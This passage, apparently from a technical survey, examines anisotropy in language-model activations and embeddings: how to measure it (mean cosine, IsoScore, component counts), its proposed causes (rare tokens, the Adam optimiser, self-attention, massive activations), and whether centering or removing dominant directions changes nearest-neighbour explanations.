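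Variance shares depend on whether they are measured by coordinate or by principal component. Here the top coordinate holds 45% of the variance and the top component holds 82%, because the dominant direction lies between two coordinate axes. Coordinates are easier to inspect, but checking only coordinates can miss most of the problem.

**Counting components** means finding how many are needed to explain a chosen share of the variance, and the result can depend on that share. At 98%, the example seems to use all three dimensions. The count can still distinguish models with the same mean cosine. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have a mean cosine of 0.99, but Holmström and colleagues found that explaining 98% of the variance takes 3,477 components in OPT and only 2 in Qwen3.

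**IsoScore** comes from Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*. It compares the variances of the principal components with a list of equal variances and gives 0 if the data lie on a line and 1 if they spread equally in all n dimensions. The published procedure has seven steps, but the algebra reduces to

IsoScore = (S² / Q − 1) / (n − 1)

where S is the sum of the component variances and Q is the sum of their squares. For the example, S² is 121, Q is 81 + 1 + 1 = 83, and the score is (121/83 − 1) / 2 = 0.23.

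Rudman and colleagues defined isotropy as equal variance in every direction and derived six requirements for measuring it, including that a measure should not change when the mean moves or when the data rotate. IsoScore met all six, while the mean cosine met only the one about rotation. This result depends partly on their definition, which leaves out the offset. Someone who searches by cosine needs to know about the offset whether or not it counts as anisotropy.

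IsoScore can also be misleading when n is large. If one of 4,096 dimensions holds half of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, the score is 0.0007. This suggests that the data lie almost on a line, but it takes 3,933 components to account for 98% of the variance. Removing the dominant direction would leave the variance exactly equal across the remaining dimensions.

Sample size matters more for IsoScore than for the mean cosine. The mean cosine of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most 0.03. IsoScore is calculated from an estimated covariance matrix, so perfectly even data gets a score of about 0.5 instead of 1 when there are only as many vectors as dimensions. With ten times as many vectors as dimensions, the score is about 0.91. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, that means collecting at least 40,000 vectors.

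### From a narrow cone to a few coordinates

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) made the mean cosine the standard measure. It examined three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average cosine between random pairs of words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed steeply to almost 1 in layer 12, the last. Activations in BERT and ELMo were also generally more alike in higher layers, with exceptions.

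A high cosine means little when random pairs score just as high, so Ethayarajh proposed subtracting the average cosine of random pairs from each score. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it can't correct a neighbour list, because subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change their order.

The pattern by layer does not hold everywhere. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) found in *The Shape of Learning* that anisotropy peaks in the middle layers of decoders, which generate text from left to right. Rudman and colleagues saw no significant fall in IsoScore from the early to the late layers of GPT-2 and BERT. The rise in GPT-2's mean cosine may therefore come mainly from a growing offset. However, all their scores for such models were below 0.18, so the scores had little room to fall.

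A narrow cone suggests that the whole space is squeezed together. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that only a few coordinates are responsible. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could split the average over 500,000 random pairs into the contributions of individual coordinates. They then removed the largest contributors and calculated r², the share of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates still explained:

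| Model | Mean cosine | Share from top coordinate | r² without top coordinate | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.99 |

All four transformers produce vectors with 768 coordinates. Word2Vec is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, and none of its 300 coordinates stands out.

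The last two columns distinguish the two forms of anisotropy. GPT-2's top coordinate accounts for three quarters of the mean cosine, but removing it leaves most of the variation intact, so it acts mainly as an offset. BERT's top coordinate also varies a lot between tokens, and removing it leaves almost none of the original pattern. These results are for random pairs. A query's nearest neighbours are an extreme selection from all pairs, so removing the coordinate could change them more or less than r² suggests.

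Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions and found that their values correlate strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. They also set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not have a similarly dominant effect on the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. Cosine neighbours in these layers may therefore reflect punctuation or position in the text more than anything the model uses to choose the next word.

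### Rare tokens and the common push

The oldest explanation for uneven geometry concerns vocabulary vectors. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) studied models with tied weights, which use the same matrix to read and predict tokens. They first argue that the vectors of under-trained tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", move away from the current activation at nearly every training step.

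These pushes add up only if they share a common direction. Gao and colleagues considered a token that never occurs in the training text and a direction that has a negative dot product with every activation. They proved that moving the token's vector in this direction always lowers the loss, however far the vector has already moved. Such a direction exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the activations, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In the invented network, every activation has a 7 in the first coordinate, so the vector (−1, 0, …, 0) has a dot product of −7 with all of them. An offset in the activations can therefore produce an offset in the token vectors.

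Real tokens do occur in the training text, and training usually penalises long vectors, so no token's vector grows without limit. But two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same sentences, and Gao and colleagues showed that, under some conditions, their optimal vectors are therefore close together.

Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) named this the common enemy effect. They traced most of the anisotropy of embeddings to a single shared shift and reported nearly perfect isotropy after subtracting the mean. The evidence for a shift is good, but the isotropy result is weaker than it seems because, as Rudman and colleagues point out, the score used is close to 1 for any data with a mean of zero, even if dominant directions remain.

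### The optimiser's part

The argument also has a gap, because the tokens that move away from an activation do not all move equally far, and the sizes matter. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) starts from the gradient. If h is the activation and p is the probability that the model gave a token, the correct token moves by (1 − p)h and every other token by −p·h, both multiplied by the learning rate.

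Suppose the model gives "the" 0.7, "keel" 0.2 and "mast" 0.1, and "the" is correct. Their output vectors move by 0.3h, −0.2h and −0.1h, which add up to zero. The moves cancel for any set of probabilities, because probabilities sum to 1. Plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate for every token, so it cannot move the mean of the output vectors, and the common push alone cannot explain a shared shift.

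Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the square of this size is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs. If "the" is 100 times as frequent as the other two tokens, Adam makes their steps ten times as large relative to the step for "the". The moves are now 0.3h, −2h and −1h, and the mean shifts by −0.9h. Steps on which a rare token is correct shift the mean the other way, but Adam doesn't ensure that the two effects cancel.

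Their remedy, Coupled Adam, gives all token vectors the same average divisor. They trained pairs of models that differed only in this respect:

| Model size and training tokens | Optimiser | Offset as share of average vector length | Correlation with human word similarity | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million, 20 billion | Adam | 82% | 0.05 | 3.03 |
| | Coupled Adam | 3% | 0.57 | 2.97 |
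| 1.3 billion, 26 billion | Adam | 45% | 0.53 | 2.433 |
| | Coupled Adam | 3% | 0.66 | 2.448 |
| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | Adam | 41% | 0.54 | 2.131 |
| | Coupled Adam | 14% | 0.67 | 2.129 |

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk changed only the suspected cause, so their experiment is the strongest causal evidence for any of the accounts. The offset almost disappeared in the small models, and cosines between embeddings went from nearly useless to informative. Subtracting the mean from the ordinary vectors might recover part of that gain without retraining. Each result for the two larger models comes from a single training run. An offset of 14% also remained in the largest model, which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect is due to weight tying, since a tied vector also receives updates through its use as an input.

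The experiments apply to vocabulary vectors, so they can't explain why activations in the middle layers resemble one another. Large differences between models' vocabularies also need explaining. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six recent models and found that GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model. Regularisation may account for some of the variation. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that weakening weight decay, the shrinking of parameters during training, substantially lowers the effective rank, an estimate of how many directions a matrix uses. This agrees with the theorem by Gao and colleagues, in which only a penalty on vector length stops unused tokens from drifting.

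### Token frequency in a newer account

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation of how token frequency affects anisotropy. They assume that representations lie near a curved surface, at least locally. If the samples around a point stay very close to it, the surface looks flat there. They argue that training on frequent tokens captures mostly the directions along these flat regions and amplifies them, which concentrates the representations in relatively few directions.

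To check the first part, Bernas and colleagues measured how far each token's embedding moved from its average position across training checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. In EuroBERT, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller version and 0.1 for the larger. They describe EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same effect, but the larger version's correlation has the opposite sign. They also found that directions estimated from activations captured more of the gradients' unevenness than random directions did.

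The account builds on earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings, but this seems to depend on the optimiser. In the experiments by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, the correlation between a token's frequency and the length of its embedding was between −0.41 and −0.66 with Adam and between 0.69 and 0.87 with Coupled Adam. The checkpoint analysis would be worth repeating on models trained with Coupled Adam.

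### Whether self-attention is to blame

Rare tokens do not seem to be the whole explanation, because anisotropy also appears in models without a vocabulary of tokens. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested models that read characters or bytes and models for speech and images. All the character-level models had high mean cosines in at least one layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes seemed to have the highest. The mean cosine was above 0.2 in every layer of every speech model. Among the image transformers, MiT and ViT were exceptions, with low values in every layer. Most convolutional networks, which have no self-attention, were close to isotropic.

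Godey and colleagues therefore looked for a cause in self-attention, the step in which each position collects information from others. It compares an attention query from one position with an attention key from each position by dot product, then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. In an untrained layer with BERT's initial settings, they added the same vector to every input and gradually made it longer. At every length, the outputs were slightly more alike than the inputs. As the vector grew, attention became sharper, with more weight on a few positions. They then followed a BERT model through training. The average attention query and average attention key gradually lined up, in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones, while attention sharpened. They suggest that training rewards sharp attention and that an offset is one way to produce it.

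Writing out the score shows which part of the offset can do this. If a is the average attention query and b the average attention key, the score for one pair is

(q + a)·(k + b) = q·k + a·k + q·b + a·b

where q and k are the parts specific to the two positions. For a given attention query, the last two terms are the same for every key, so they cancel when the scores become weights. Only a·k can sharpen attention. It gives some keys a bonus for every attention query, which is also how an offset in the activations creates hubs in a neighbour search.

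The mechanism is plausible, but the training evidence is a correlation from one run of one model. *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) finds that large Pythia models are isotropic, although they are ordinary transformers with self-attention. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer attribute this to the absence of weight tying in these models. Together with ViT and MiT, the Pythia results rule out the strong claim in Godey and colleagues' title that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention, though self-attention may still favour an offset.

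### Massive activations

In many recent language models, a few entries of the activation vectors are far larger than the rest. Sun and colleagues (2024) named them **massive activations**. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) summarises their findings that these values occur in a few fixed coordinates and on particular types of token, often the first in the text, and stay almost constant through most of the middle layers. They act as constant bias terms that the model depends on, and later layers direct much of their attention to the tokens that carry them.

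The small share of tokens affected is enough to distort the measurements. Suppose that activations have 4,096 coordinates with a variance of 1 each, and that the first token of every 128-token passage also has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate. That coordinate then accounts for 65% of the total variance. Leaving out the first tokens removes this dominant direction. If they are included when the activations of each passage are averaged, every average contains part of the large value, and two unrelated passages would have a cosine of about 0.66 instead of 0. The geometry is therefore worth measuring with and without the first token before applying any correction.

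*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces these values to one layer, in the weights of its normalisation step and of its feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the source down to a single coordinate of the feed-forward network's input, which is fixed for each model. When the value of that coordinate passes a threshold, the feed-forward network's output is approximately a mixture of a few columns of its last weight matrix. Those columns have very large entries in the affected coordinates, so the output does too. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the spike persists in later layers.

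Changes to the architecture can shrink massive activations. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) adds learned gates that can scale down attention's output. In its baseline model, massive activations appear in the output of the sixth layer's feed-forward network, and gating reduces them. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found in a small pilot study that a gate lowered the average largest value from 74.9 to 36.2. Another design, attention residuals, replaces the running sum over layers with a weighted average of earlier outputs, and lowered the value from 97.9 to 38.9. Part of this drop is automatic, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest of its inputs.

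Other designs have failed to eliminate massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the information they use to predict the next token. The spike reappeared inside that channel, again in a fixed coordinate and on the first token. Pressure to keep the channel sparse made the spike larger. Someone explaining a new model's activations can't assume from its design that the spikes are gone, but can check with one pass over a few texts.

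### Unevenness that carries meaning

Some uneven variance comes from what the activations represent. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that isotropy is incompatible with clusters. For example, a set of 100-dimensional activations might come half from recipes and half from contracts, with a variance of 1 in every dimension within each group. If the group means lie 10 apart along one direction, the overall variance in that direction rises from 1 to 26 and the IsoScore falls from 1 to 0.19. That direction dominates by any of the measures of spread, but removing it would also remove the separation between recipes and contracts.

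## Testing whether uneven geometry changes the neighbours

To test whether a suspected distortion affects the neighbours, one can remove it, search again and see which neighbours change. Statistics for the whole set of vectors, such as an average cosine of 0.99 or a single direction with half the variance, don't show that any neighbour list is wrong.

### The before-and-after test

The test uses the same queries and reference set as the hub count:

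1. Search with the original vectors and store the k nearest neighbours of every query.
2. Subtract the mean vector and search again.
3. In separate runs, remove the top one, five and ten principal directions. Keeping these runs apart from step 2 shows whether the offset or the dominant directions matter.
4. For each query, count how many of the k neighbours appear both before and after.
5. Where the lists differ, check which one is better. Models with a known hidden word allow a direct check. Otherwise, someone can judge the two lists without knowing which is which.

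The average overlap doesn't show how the losses are spread across queries. With lists of ten, an average of nine could mean that every query lost one neighbour, or that a tenth of the queries lost all ten. Recording each lost neighbour's new rank is also useful. If the candidates ranked 5 to 15 have almost the same score, a tiny change will reorder them, so a drop from rank 8 to rank 12 means little, but a drop from rank 1 to rank 4,000 means that the distortion had put the label at rank 1.

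A low overlap does not prove that either list is bad. Krojer and colleagues counted shared neighbours in this way when they retrained the connector of one LatentLens model under different conditions. With a new random seed, only 2.5 of the top five tokens stayed the same on average, but the share of interpretable visual tokens changed by 0.4 percentage points, because the new neighbours were similar words. When they trained the model to answer only whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the picture, the overlap fell to zero and the interpretable share fell by 34 points. The few words still counted as interpretable were generic, such as "upper" and "background".

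### What a high average cosine leaves open

Adding the same offset to every activation can raise the average cosine to 0.99 without changing any neighbour list. Suppose the activations are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and each also has the value 10 in one extra coordinate. The cosine between x and y is then (100 + x·y) / 101, where x·y is the dot product without the extra coordinate. Random pairs have an average cosine of 0.99, but the cosine still increases with x·y, so the neighbours are in the same order as they would be without the extra coordinate. Subtracting the mean lowers the average cosine to 0, and the neighbour lists before and after subtraction overlap by 100%.

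This works because all the points are equally far from their mean, in directions at right angles to the offset. In real activations those distances vary, so centering can reorder the neighbours. How often this happens has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the average cosine.

Tacheny (2026), in *Calibrated Similarity For Reliable Geometric Analysis Of Embedding Spaces*, makes the same distinction between the values of similarity scores and their order. Raw cosines in pretrained embedding spaces agree well with human judgments about which pairs are more similar, even though anisotropy squeezes the values into a narrow band near the top of the scale. Tacheny corrects the values with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls. Like subtracting the average cosine of random pairs, this makes the scores easier to read but can't improve the order of the neighbours.

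### Dominant directions and the choice of similarity function

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) is the most thorough test of rankings. It tests 19 similarity functions on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, using seven datasets of sentence pairs. Three have human similarity ratings, and the others record whether two sentences are paraphrases or whether one follows from the other. For every combination of model, function and dataset, Parupudi measured the rank correlation between the similarity scores and the dataset's ratings or labels.

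The results depended on how much of the total variance the top coordinate held. In ten encoders it held less than 1%, and there the best alternative beat cosine by an average of only 0.001. In the other nine, the average advantage was 0.055, compared with a correlation of 0.324 for cosine itself. These are six of the encoders:

| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs | Variance share of top coordinate | Gain of best alternative over cosine |
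|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% | 0.148 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% | 0.067 |
| ELECTRA | 0.907 | 10.1% | 0.060 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 8.4% | 0.057 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.415 | 0.5% | 0.004 |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.051 | 0.4% | −0.001 |

Across all 19, the variance share had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain. The linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an outlier. The mean cosine was less closely related to the gain, with a linear correlation of 0.69. Among the encoders, for example, E5-large has a higher mean cosine than Qwen2.5-7B (0.70 against 0.57), but cosine works as well as anything else on E5-large and clearly does worse than the best alternative on Qwen2.5-7B.

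The function that gained most compares the order of the coordinates instead of their values. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation depends on position in the text and the other three on the subject. The query is (50, 3, 2, 1), and the candidates are a at (20, 3, 2, 1) and b at (50, 1, 2, 3):

| Candidate | Cosine | Rank correlation of coordinates | Cosine without the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
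| a, same subject | 0.994 | **1.0** | **1.00** |
| b, same position | **0.998** | 0.2 | 0.71 |

Cosine similarity ranks b first because the first coordinate makes up nearly all of the dot product. In the rank correlation, that coordinate counts only as the largest of four, so a ranks first. Removing the coordinate makes a rank first under cosine similarity as well.

Parupudi ran the corresponding experiment on the real encoders, removing principal directions and scoring the pairs again. In the nine encoders with a dominant coordinate, removing one direction raised cosine's average correlation from 0.324 to 0.364 and shrank the advantage of the alternatives by 38%. Removing ten raised the correlation to 0.417 and shrank the advantage by 87%. Cosine improved for all nine encoders. In the other ten encoders, its correlation fell by an average of 0.014, presumably because their leading directions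 carry useful information.

Removing ten random directions instead shrank the advantage by only 10%. This control is weaker than it seems, because a random direction in 768 dimensions holds on average 0.13% of the variance. It rules out that removing any ten dimensions would have helped, but it doesn't show that the dominant directions contained only noise. Parupudi does not call the experiment a clean causal proof.

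Eight of the nine affected encoders are plain language models, without the later training that makes sentence embedders suitable for cosine. This matters because activation explanations usually concern such models. However, the test used one vector per sentence and ranked given pairs, while an explanation ranks thousands of candidates for one activation and shows only the top few. A direction that makes the ranking of all pairs less accurate could affect the top few candidates more or less than it affects the full ranking.

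The 1% boundary doesn't transfer directly either. If variance were spread evenly, each coordinate would hold 0.13% of it with 768 coordinates and 0.024% with 4,096. A 1% share is therefore about eight times the even share in the first case and 41 times in the second.

### Outlying coordinates in LatentLens

Krojer and colleagues had reason to look for dominant coordinates because the visual tokens in their models had very long vectors. They took the longest visual token from each of nine models and plotted its coordinates. The values formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so the length came from all 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates together. The standard deviation was about 10 to 20 in the models built on OLMo and about 1,700 to 11,000 in the others. With 4,096 coordinates, a standard deviation of 1,700 gives a length of 1,700 × √4,096, or about 109,000, without any outliers. This fits the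 team's finding that outlying coordinates do not systematically dominate the cosine.

That is reassuring about single coordinates, but an offset or a dominant direction can be spread over all of them. If every visual token were the same vector, with a bell-shaped distribution of values, plus a small difference, no coordinate would stand out, yet the average cosine between visual tokens would be close to 1. Centering the vectors and repeating the search could detect this, which a histogram of one vector can't do.

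For two of the combinations with CLIP, the cosines between visual tokens and their nearest text activations at layer 16 had peaks at 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4. Cosines that low make it unlikely that the images and texts share a long offset. The visual tokens could still have an offset of their own, which would favour text vectors that point the same way.

### Four measures of sharing between languages

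In the study by Holmström and colleagues, the same vectors lead to opposite conclusions depending on how a measure handles the dominant directions. They asked how far multilingual models represent different languages in the same way, using 1,012 sentences translated into ten languages. Their 21 models come from five families and have between 125 million and 14 billion parameters. They compared four measures:

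- **Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** checks whether sentences that are similar in one language are also similar in another.
- **Average neuron correlation (ANC)** takes each coordinate separately, correlates its values between translations and averages the results.
- **The Gaussian-mixture measure** keeps enough principal components to cover 98% of the variance and fits a bell-shaped cloud to each language. The score is the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own.
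- **Interlingual local overlap (ILO)** looks at each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine. It is high if many tokens have at least three other languages among their neighbours, and if each language reaches most of the others somewhere in its lists.

As an outside check, the researchers fine-tuned every model on English data for five tasks and tested it in the other languages. Here are the results for four models:

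| Model | Mean cosine | Components kept | Gaussian-mixture score | ILO | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The Gaussian-mixture measure puts the multilingual XGLM level with OPT, which was trained mainly on English. ILO puts XGLM close to BLOOM, and this placement fits the accuracies much better. Across the 21 models, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.90 for ILO, 0.84 for ANC, 0.52 for the Gaussian-mixture measure and 0.14 for CKA.

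Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise a token's language from different parts of its activation. The probes did no better than chance (10% with ten languages) on the two components the projection kept for the middle layers of BLOOM-7.1B and Qwen3-8B. They were right 96–99% of the time on everything the projection discarded.

The high scores are therefore close to what the measure would produce if it had no information about language. Ten identical clouds would each fit a given token best a tenth of the time, giving a score of 0.90, which is exactly the score for Qwen3-8B. The measure seems to show perfect sharing because it has discarded the evidence of any difference.

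The same problem can affect neighbour searches, because large reference sets are often compressed by keeping only the components that cover most of the variance. In these layers, keeping 98% of the variance would reduce each activation from thousands of numbers to two, and the search would rank labels by those two alone. Massive activations are a plausible cause of this concentration of variance. Repeating the analysis without the first token of each sentence would test this explanation.

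CKA's narrow range, from 0.58 to 0.73, may come from dominant directions, because CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance. ANC counts every coordinate equally and avoids that problem. Holmström and colleagues attribute the range to the direction that all activations share, but their formula subtracts the mean first, so a shared offset can't affect CKA.

### A stable total with unstable lists

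Holmström and colleagues ran part of the before-and-after test for ILO. They subtracted each layer's mean activation, repeated the neighbour search and recalculated the score. The score changed by an average of 0.003 across the 21 models, and by at most 0.010 in any one model. They conclude that the offset does not appreciably inflate the score.

This is good evidence about ILO, but it doesn't show that the neighbours stayed the same. Suppose an English token has two English neighbours and one each from French, German and Spanish. After centering, it has two different English neighbours and one each from Russian, Turkish and Arabic. All five neighbours have changed, but the token still has three other languages in its list, so it counts exactly as before. An explanation made from the second list could differ from one made from the first in all five labels. The searches that produced the 0.003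 would also give the overlap between the two lists for each token, with almost no extra computation.

The result changed when the researchers averaged each sentence's activations before searching. Centering then moved ILO by 0.043 on average and by up to 0.127, with the largest shifts in the most anisotropic models. Averaging probably makes the offset more important. If a sentence has 25 tokens and their deviations from the mean are independent, averaging divides the typical deviation by five and leaves the offset unchanged. A test on single-token activations is therefore weak evidence about a search that uses averaged ones.

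Even the larger shift did little harm to the measure's main use. The uncentered sentence version correlated at 0.93 with accuracy in other languages, compared with 0.90 for the token version. The two most accurate model families, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the most anisotropic, so anisotropy doesn't seem to stop a model from working well across languages.

Clustering had already given a similar result. *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* (Ait-Saada and Nadif, 2023) tested how well sentence vectors formed meaningful groups, and found that anisotropy had a limited impact whether directions or Euclidean distances were compared. A shared offset can't change Euclidean distances, and a clustering score ignores changes inside a group. If "anchor" replaces "harbour" as the nearest neighbour of a sailing text, both may still be in the same cluster. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality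 of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) contrasts this with sentence similarity and retrieval, where several teams improved performance by making vectors more isotropic, and suggests that the best level of isotropy depends on the task. Nearest-neighbour explanations are closer to retrieval, because individual items matter in both.

### Hubs without anisotropy, and the reverse

Correcting uneven geometry won't necessarily remove hubs. Gaussian points in 100 dimensions have no offset and equal variance in every direction, yet a Euclidean search among them gives a k-skewness of about 19. Conversely, the evenly filled sphere shifted by 10 has an average cosine of 0.99 but, like any evenly filled sphere, has no hubs.

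*Hubness, Not Anisotropy, Drives Cross-Lingual Retrieval Asymmetry in Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026) tried to separate the effects of hubness and anisotropy in working systems. It used five embedding models (two from OpenAI and one each from Gemini, Mistral and Qwen) to turn 6,518 idioms and proverbs in English, Bangla, Hindi and Arabic into vectors. Even when an English proverb's nearest neighbour in Arabic is its translation, the translation's nearest neighbour in English is often something else. The study measured how often two items are each other's nearest neighbours, and looked for properties of the vectors that predict when they aren't.

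In a regression with several predictors, the presence of hubs explained 30% of the variation that the other predictors left unexplained (partial R² = 0.302), while anisotropy explained 0.3%. Hubs accounted for 49.5% of the regression's total explanatory power, 1.68 times as much as the next predictor. The researchers had preregistered their five experiments and the results that would count against their hypothesis.

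Part of the link between hubs and failed matches is arithmetic, though. If 200 English proverbs have the same Arabic nearest neighbour, at least 199 of those pairs must be wrong. Hubs therefore guarantee some failures, whereas an offset doesn't. The regression shows how much of the observed failure hubs account for, but some connection was to be expected.

The interventions are more informative. Using CSLS, which lowers the scores of vectors that are close to everything, closed 63.5% of the gap between the worst and best rates of mutual matching. Its average effect within a model was 130 times that of deleting the hub vectors. The exact ratio is unreliable because the effect of deletion was very small. Deletion would have little effect if the next most central vectors became hubs instead, as they would in Gaussian data. The study concludes that the problem lies in the similarity function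 and not in particular vectors.

### Why these findings are compatible

Holmström and colleagues subtracted the mean but kept the dominant directions, even in models where two such directions hold 98% of the variance. Parupudi removed the dominant directions, and cosine similarity then agreed better with the labels in every affected encoder. A small effect from centering therefore doesn't imply that removing dominant directions will also have a small effect.

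The studies also used different encoders. The five models in the proverb study are products meant for similarity search. If they resemble Parupudi's evenly spread encoders, anisotropy may vary too little among them to predict anything. It might be a stronger predictor in a regression on GPT-2, ELECTRA and Qwen2.5.

The measured outcomes also differ. Parupudi measured how well scores agree with labels over all pairs, which can improve while a few vectors still fill most of the neighbour lists. Mutual matching can also improve without making the scores agree better with human ratings. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* that even an isotropic set can have its languages in the wrong places relative to one another. If English and Arabic activations lie on opposite sides of the overall mean, subtracting that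 mean leaves the distance between them unchanged, and an English query may still find only English neighbours.

Activations from the middle layers of a plain language model probably resemble Parupudi's affected group more than the commercial embedders, so dominant directions are the first thing to test there. Recounting the hubs after each removal requires no extra searches. If "current" drops from 60% of the lists to 1% once the mean is removed, the offset made it a hub. If it stays near 60% after every removal and the judges still find that it doesn't fit, the similarity score needs changing and the vectors need no further correction.

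## Correcting the vectors: centering, removing dominant directions and whitening

Four corrections change the vectors before the nearest-neighbour search. Centering subtracts their mean, component removal deletes the directions with the most variance, standardising gives every coordinate the same variance, and whitening gives every direction the same variance. All four rely on statistics from a sample of vectors, so a poor sample can make the explanations worse than they would be without correction.

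### Centering

Centering replaces each vector x with x − μ, where μ is the mean of a sample of activations. The sample can be small, because with 1,000 independent activations the error in the mean is only about 3% as long as a typical activation's deviation from the mean. The choice of texts matters more than the sample's size. If the texts are all about sailing, the mean includes what sailing texts have in common, and subtracting it removes what the explanation should show.

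In the invented network, the ten activations have the mean (7, 0.1, …, 0.1) and the eleven vocabulary vectors have the mean (1, 0.09, …, 0.09). Centering each set by subtracting its own mean gives cosines with the sailing text of 1.00 for "ship", 0 for "current" and −0.11 for each of the nine other subject words. "Current" no longer comes first for any text, but it comes second for all ten because its cosine of 0 is still higher than those of the nine wrong subject words.

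Suzuki, Hara and colleagues (2013), in *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs*, explain why this works for dot products. Take two reference vectors, h and l, and let the query x vary:

1. The vector h scores higher than l whenever (h − l)·x is positive.
2. Averaged over all queries, this difference is (h − l)·μ, where μ is the mean of the queries. If h has the larger dot product with μ, it therefore has an advantage before any particular query comes in.
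3. After centering, the difference is (h − l)·(x − μ), which averages zero. If its distribution is roughly symmetric, each vector wins about half the time.

Suzuki and colleagues tested centering on word-count vectors, using the classes of the nearest neighbours to identify the sense of an ambiguous word or the topic of a document. They scaled the vectors to length 1, centred them and compared them by dot product. They also tried weighted centering, which gives points with a high average similarity more weight in the mean and so moves the origin closer to the hubs. F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100:

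| Data | F1: cosine | F1: centred | F1: weighted | k-skewness: cosine | k-skewness: centred | k-skewness: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 60.3 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 4.55 | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| Reuters | 56.7 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 1.61 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Newsgroups | 76.5 | 79.0 | 79.4 | 4.37 | 1.56 | 1.68 |

Plain centering accounts for most of the improvement, and the weights add little.

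The argument covers average scores, but neighbour lists depend on the highest ones. A longer vector has more variable dot products, so it reaches the top of more lists. The 10,000 Gaussian points in 300 dimensions already have a mean of about zero. When their neighbours are ranked by dot product, a vector of average squared length has an expected count of about 10. The expected count rises to 21 if the squared length is two standard deviations above average, and falls to 4 if it is two standard deviations below. These differences are much smaller than with Euclidean distance, where the shorter vector had a count of about 48. Using cosine after centering removes them for Gaussian data. However, it also scales up any vector very close to the mean, and what is left of such a vector after centering may be mostly noise.

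### Separate means for separate sets

Activations and vocabulary vectors have different means. So do activations from different layers, and images and texts in CLIP. If x is a query, z a reference vector, m the mean of the queries and n the mean of the reference set, the centred dot product is

(x − m)·(z − n) = x·z − m·z + terms that are the same for every reference vector

Only the queries' mean can therefore change the ranking with the dot product. With cosine, the reference mean can also change the ranking, because it affects the length of z − n.

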